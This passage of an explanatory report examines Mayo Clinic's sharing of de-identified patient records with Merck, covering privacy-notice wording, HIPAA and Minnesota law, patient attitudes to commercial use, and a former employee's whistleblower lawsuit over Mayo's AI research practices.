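If Merck pays an ordinary subscription for Orchestrate, Mayo gets its money whether or not Merck finds a useful target. Royalties would give Mayo more reason to make the research succeed, but its doctors would then be prescribing a drug from which their employer profits.

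Reputation is probably worth more to Mayo than fees. In MPR News' *‘If you’re not first, you’re last’* (2026), Francis Shen, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that leading in AI attracts patients, often affluent ones. For instance, a hospital known for detecting breast cancer six months earlier than its rivals would draw everyone in the region who could afford to go there. Mayo is also developing a healthcare AI model with Microsoft, and having a large drug company as a customer strengthens its claim to lead the field. But because Mayo depends on its reputation, a privacy scandal would do it more damage than it would a less well-known hospital.

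### Precure

Mayo also plans to form a company called Precure with Thermo Fisher, one of the largest makers of laboratory instruments. Precure will generate molecular data at population scale to help develop diagnostic tests, treatments and other products, Taylor (2026) reported on 21 September in *Mayo Clinic, Thermo Fisher partner to create biomedical database*.

The name comes from Precure Research, a Mayo research programme that aims to detect disease before symptoms appear. It combines tissue and blood samples, gene and protein measurements, medical records and data from wearable devices. Mayo Clinic wants the programme to become its largest integrated collection of samples and health data, and will start with diseases of the brain, heart, kidneys, liver and lungs. Its examples include Alzheimer's disease and heart failure but none of the three diseases in the Merck agreement. However,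 one of those three, multiple sclerosis, affects the brain, and the programme will also study inflammation.

Merck most needs molecular data from Mayo on many patients whose later medical history is known, and Precure could provide them. Samples taken before diagnosis would be especially valuable. But Merck may not get these data under its present agreement. A separate company would have its own reasons to charge for access and to sell the same access to AstraZeneca or Lilly.

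### What Mayo tells its patients

Mayo Clinic tells patients in its privacy notice, *Your Information. Your Rights. Our Responsibilities*, that it may remove identifying details from health information and share the result for research, to improve care, and "to develop and improve AI tools and models". A separate passage on AI adds that Mayo may share de-identified information, or "where appropriate" health information, with partners that help it develop such tools.

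Mayo added the passage on AI to its privacy notice on 9 February 2026, nine days before it announced the Merck agreement. The timing may be a coincidence, since new federal rules on addiction treatment records required American hospitals to revise their notices by 16 February. Changes to the notice apply to all the information Mayo already holds, so the new wording also covers people it last treated decades ago.

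The notice doesn't mention that Merck is using the data or that companies pay for access. Mayo promises never to sell or rent patients' names and addresses, but that promise doesn't stop it from charging for records without them. Patients can ask for a list of everyone Mayo has shared their health information with in the past six years, but federal law doesn't require hospitals to include recipients of de-identified data.

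Patients can opt out of the hospital directory, the electronic exchange of their records with other healthcare organisations, and messages about fundraising, products or research. The notice offers no opt-out from de-identification or the sharing of de-identified data. Private-pay patients "may be able to" keep their information out of research, but Mayo doesn't explain how, or whether this covers de-identified records.

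Mayo gives patients more choice about a more visible use of AI. It records some conversations between patients and nurses for software to process, and patients can opt out, according to 404 Media's *Mayo Clinic is Using AI to Listen to Emergency Room Visits*. Some patients probably don't know they are being recorded, a common weakness of opt-outs.

The notice covers only Mayo's own hospitals and clinics. The Platform's data may also include records of patients at the Mercy chain or Einstein in São Paulo who have never visited Mayo. These patients have to rely on what their own hospitals told them.

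### What the law requires

HIPAA lets hospitals de-identify records without asking the patients, and it exempts properly de-identified data from its general ban on selling health information without written permission. Under federal research rules, if researchers can't readily tell whose records they are studying, the work generally doesn't count as research on human subjects and needs neither consent nor approval by an ethics board. Collecting new tissue samples is different because someone has to approach the patient.

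Minnesota, where Mayo has its headquarters, is stricter. Under the Minnesota Health Records Act, a hospital generally needs a patient's signed consent to release their health records unless another law specifically allows it. For research by outsiders, the hospital must tell patients in writing that it may release their records and that they may object, and it must make reasonable efforts to get a general authorisation. If a patient objects, the hospital may not release the records. Patients can also ask when the hospital released a record and how to contact the researcher who received it.

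The Act would give patients most of what the privacy notice doesn't if it applied to Merck, but it is unclear whether it does. The Act lacks HIPAA's detailed standard for de-identified data, and a court might decide that a record without identifying details is no longer a patient's health record. Mayo could also argue that it releases nothing, because the records stay on its own system.

Mayo has asked patients for a general research authorisation since the 1990s, and its researchers routinely exclude people who refused. Mayo does not appear to have said whether a refusal also keeps someone's record out of the data Merck uses. A patient who wants to stay out should probably refuse the authorisation and ask Mayo's privacy office that question in writing.

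Another Minnesota law requires written informed consent to collect or use genetic information, which it defines as information about an identifiable person. Mayo can therefore argue that the law doesn't cover a de-identified genome. That argument is weaker for a genome than for a blood test, because a genome can itself be used to identify someone.

Patients can sue under the Minnesota Act, though not under HIPAA. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mayo Clinic sued over former employee wrongfully viewing 1,600 patients' medical records* describes patients suing under the Act after an employee viewed names, birth dates, notes and images without permission. This kind of snooping requires no AI or re-identification, and it is a more familiar danger than anything Merck might do inside the container.

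Patients whose de-identified records a company has used would find it harder to sue. Matt Dinerstein, a former patient of the University of Chicago's hospital, sued the university and Google in 2019 because the hospital had shared records that still included dates and doctors' notes. A federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2023 because Dinerstein had not shown that Google had identified him or was about to. Patients may therefore be unable to sue in federal court over the risk of being identified until harm has occurred or is imminent.

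### The objections of 2020

The dispute over Mayo's use of patient data became public well before the Merck agreement. In June 2020, Casey Ross of the health news site STAT reported on the 16 data deals and the ethical concerns about them. The main objections were about consent, how much Mayo disclosed, and who should profit.

One objection is that patients consented through general forms, often years earlier, without having commercial AI in mind. Mayo partly accepted this. Andy Danielsen, the chairman of its investment arm, said Mayo was working from consents "that everybody felt good about several years ago", while society's idea of privacy kept changing. Mayo began to review its forms and asked a group of executives, doctors and lawyers to work out when patients should get a specific disclosure or a chance to opt out.

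More than six years later, Mayo has improved what it tells patients more than the choices it gives them. Its notice now mentions AI and de-identified data but offers no way to opt out of their use. Patients still get a general description of possible uses rather than a list of projects. Mayo could publish such a list without asking anyone's consent, naming each company, its purpose and the kinds of data it uses. This would cost little, and a patient with multiple sclerosis could then find out that Merck was studying the disease in Mayo's records.

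Mayo also set up a patient advisory committee in 2020 to assess data deals. Neither Mayo nor Merck appears to have said whether the committee reviewed their agreement or could have blocked it. A committee that reviews deals in private may improve them, but other patients can't judge how well it represents them.

Mayo's strongest reply, in 2020, was that it was introducing technology to keep patient data under its own control. It has largely done this with Data Behind Glass, which now keeps the data under Mayo's control when outside customers use it. Mayo also said in 2020 that a few Google employees might see identifiable records in limited circumstances, for example to help combine data for AI research when removing identities wasn't practical. Halamka, the Platform's president, said Mayo would control their access. Merck and Mayo have announced only the use of de-identified data.

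The objection about profit remains even with control over the data. If patients' records help Merck develop a drug, Merck earns the sales revenue and Mayo may earn fees or royalties, while the patients may have to pay for the drug. American law gives patients little claim to a share. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), California's highest court ruled that a leukaemia patient did not own the cells his doctor had turned into a commercial product, but that the doctor should have disclosed his financial interest.

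Individual payments would be tiny. If Merck paid Mayo $100 million and Mayo divided it among the 15.2 million patients in its data, each would get $6.58. One record adds almost nothing to a study, and most of the work is in collecting, cleaning and analysing millions of them. It would be better to share the gains collectively, such as through a research fund for the three diseases or a lower price for a drug that the data helped to produce. Mayo said in 2020 that it doesn't sell patient data to brokers. As a nonprofit, it has to reinvest any surplus in its work, though that doesn't guarantee that patients with eczema will benefit from research on eczema.

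### What patients think of commercial use

American patients are generally willing to share their data and samples with researchers at their own hospital, but much less willing to share them with companies. Jihoon Kim and colleagues surveyed 1,246 patients at two academic hospitals in California and published the results in 2019. About 4% declined to share their data and samples with their own hospital's researchers, 28% with other nonprofit institutions, and 47% with for-profit ones.

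Kayte Spector-Bagdady and colleagues asked Americans about the commercial use of samples stored in biobanks. In their 2018 results, 67% wanted clear notice that companies might use the samples, but only 23% were comfortable with this. On profits, 62% thought the money should only support future research, and 41% supported sharing it with the public.

These surveys don't fit the Merck agreement exactly, because Merck can't take the records away, and people who object to "sharing with a company" may be picturing a file that leaves the hospital. Few respondents will have thought much about de-identification. Still, Merck and Mayo can't assume that a patient who trusts Mayo's doctors also approves of Mayo having a drug company as a customer.

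Patients' responses to an actual authorisation form may matter more than their answers to a survey. When Minnesota introduced its rule on research authorisation, Steven Jacobsen and colleagues at Mayo checked how a sample of the clinic's patients had responded. They reported in 1999 that about 3% had refused, or about 21% if people who never returned the form were counted as refusals.

This suggests that an opt-out would do Merck very little harm. Losing 3% of patients at random would widen a study's margin of error by about 1.5%, and losing 21% would widen it by about 12%. If refusals reached the 47% in the California survey, the margin would grow by more than a third. Refusals aren't random, and even a small number could matter in a study of a rare variant. But if most people would refuse once asked about commercial use, that would be a reason to give them the choice.

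Asking patients for consent can also harm them if it slows useful research. David Singletary, whose company helps hospitals protect patient data, told MPR News that he worries more about delays to new cures than about bad actors in hospitals. The risk of delay is a good reason not to seek new consent from millions of people for each project. It is a weaker reason not to offer a standing opt-out, which Mayo could apply once, before any company starts work.

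### The whistleblower lawsuit

On 6 July 2026, Traci Tamiko Eto, Mayo's former director of research operations, sued the clinic in federal court in Minnesota. Eto alleges that Mayo forced her out because she had warned that it was putting speed before accuracy and privacy in its AI work. She had joined in December 2023 to help bring Mayo's research into line with federal standards for AI, and oversaw 36 employees.

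The allegation closest to Merck's project concerns Mayo Clinic Platform. Eto says she told her superiors in early 2024 that the institutional review board, the ethics committee for research on people, had not properly reviewed some of the Platform's steps for de-identifying data. MPR News' *Lawsuit alleges Mayo Clinic cuts corners with AI* reports that, according to the complaint, her supervisor didn't dispute the substance of the concern but said another review would slow research and make Mayo lose its competitive advantage.

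Other allegations involve patient samples and genomes. According to DHInsights, Eto claims she was told to approve the sale of samples to a commercial buyer without review by the board. She also objected to a government-funded project that would have put patients' genome data into a widely accessible database, which their consent forms did not cover.

In the most widely reported claim, Eto alleges that the people studying MAYA, a digital assistant, deleted unfavourable results, and that ten other whistleblower reports accused them of trying to hide a 67% error rate. Eto also alleges that a colleague authorised the use of an experimental device in heart surgery without the board's review.

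Eto took her concerns to Mayo's legal department in February 2025. According to her account in *AI expert alleges Mayo Clinic fired her over compliance complaints* (Romero, 2026), Mayo then excluded her from leadership meetings, gave her a $7,000 raise and a thank-you note in March, and within weeks told her to resign or face consequences in her personnel file. While she was on medical leave, Mayo told her that it was cutting her job, and her employment ended on 1 December 2025. If accurate, this order of events supports her claim of retaliation, but so far it is only her account.

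Mayo told MedCity News (2026) that its research is "conducted in accordance with applicable laws and regulations", and later told MPR News that it "categorically denies" the allegations. In late July, it filed a 33-page memorandum disputing the claims, especially the claim that it dismissed Eto for discriminatory reasons. Paubox, a company that sells secure email to healthcare organisations, cites a local newspaper's report that Mayo has asked the court to dismiss the case. As of early December, no court appears to have ruled on any of the claims.

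The published accounts of the complaint don't mention Merck, and Eto left Mayo eleven weeks before it announced the agreement. DHInsights describes the disputed de-identification steps as part of sharing data with healthcare providers around the world, not with drug companies. But Merck works through the same Platform, and some of the records it can use come from hospitals in that network, so the allegation, if true, matters to Merck's project even though Merck had no part in it.

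Even if an ethics board never reviewed how the data was disguised, it could still be disguised well enough to protect patients' identities, because the board and a statistical expert do different jobs. The missing review would be more worrying as a sign of how Mayo handles objections, because patients and Merck both rely on Mayo to refuse requests that it could profit from granting.

A trial, if there is one, may not settle whether Mayo's de-identification process was lawful. Eto is suing for retaliation under the False Claims Act, which protects people who report suspected fraud against the government, and under two laws on disability and medical leave. The fraud law is relevant because Mayo must certify that it follows federal research rules when it accepts federal grants. To win on that claim, Eto needs to show that she reasonably believed she was reporting a violation and that Mayo punished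 her for it, but not that the process was unlawful. Mayo could also win without a ruling on the process, by showing that it cut her job for another reason. Veronica Nannis, a lawyer who handles such cases, told DHInsights that they take two to three years "if they're fast".
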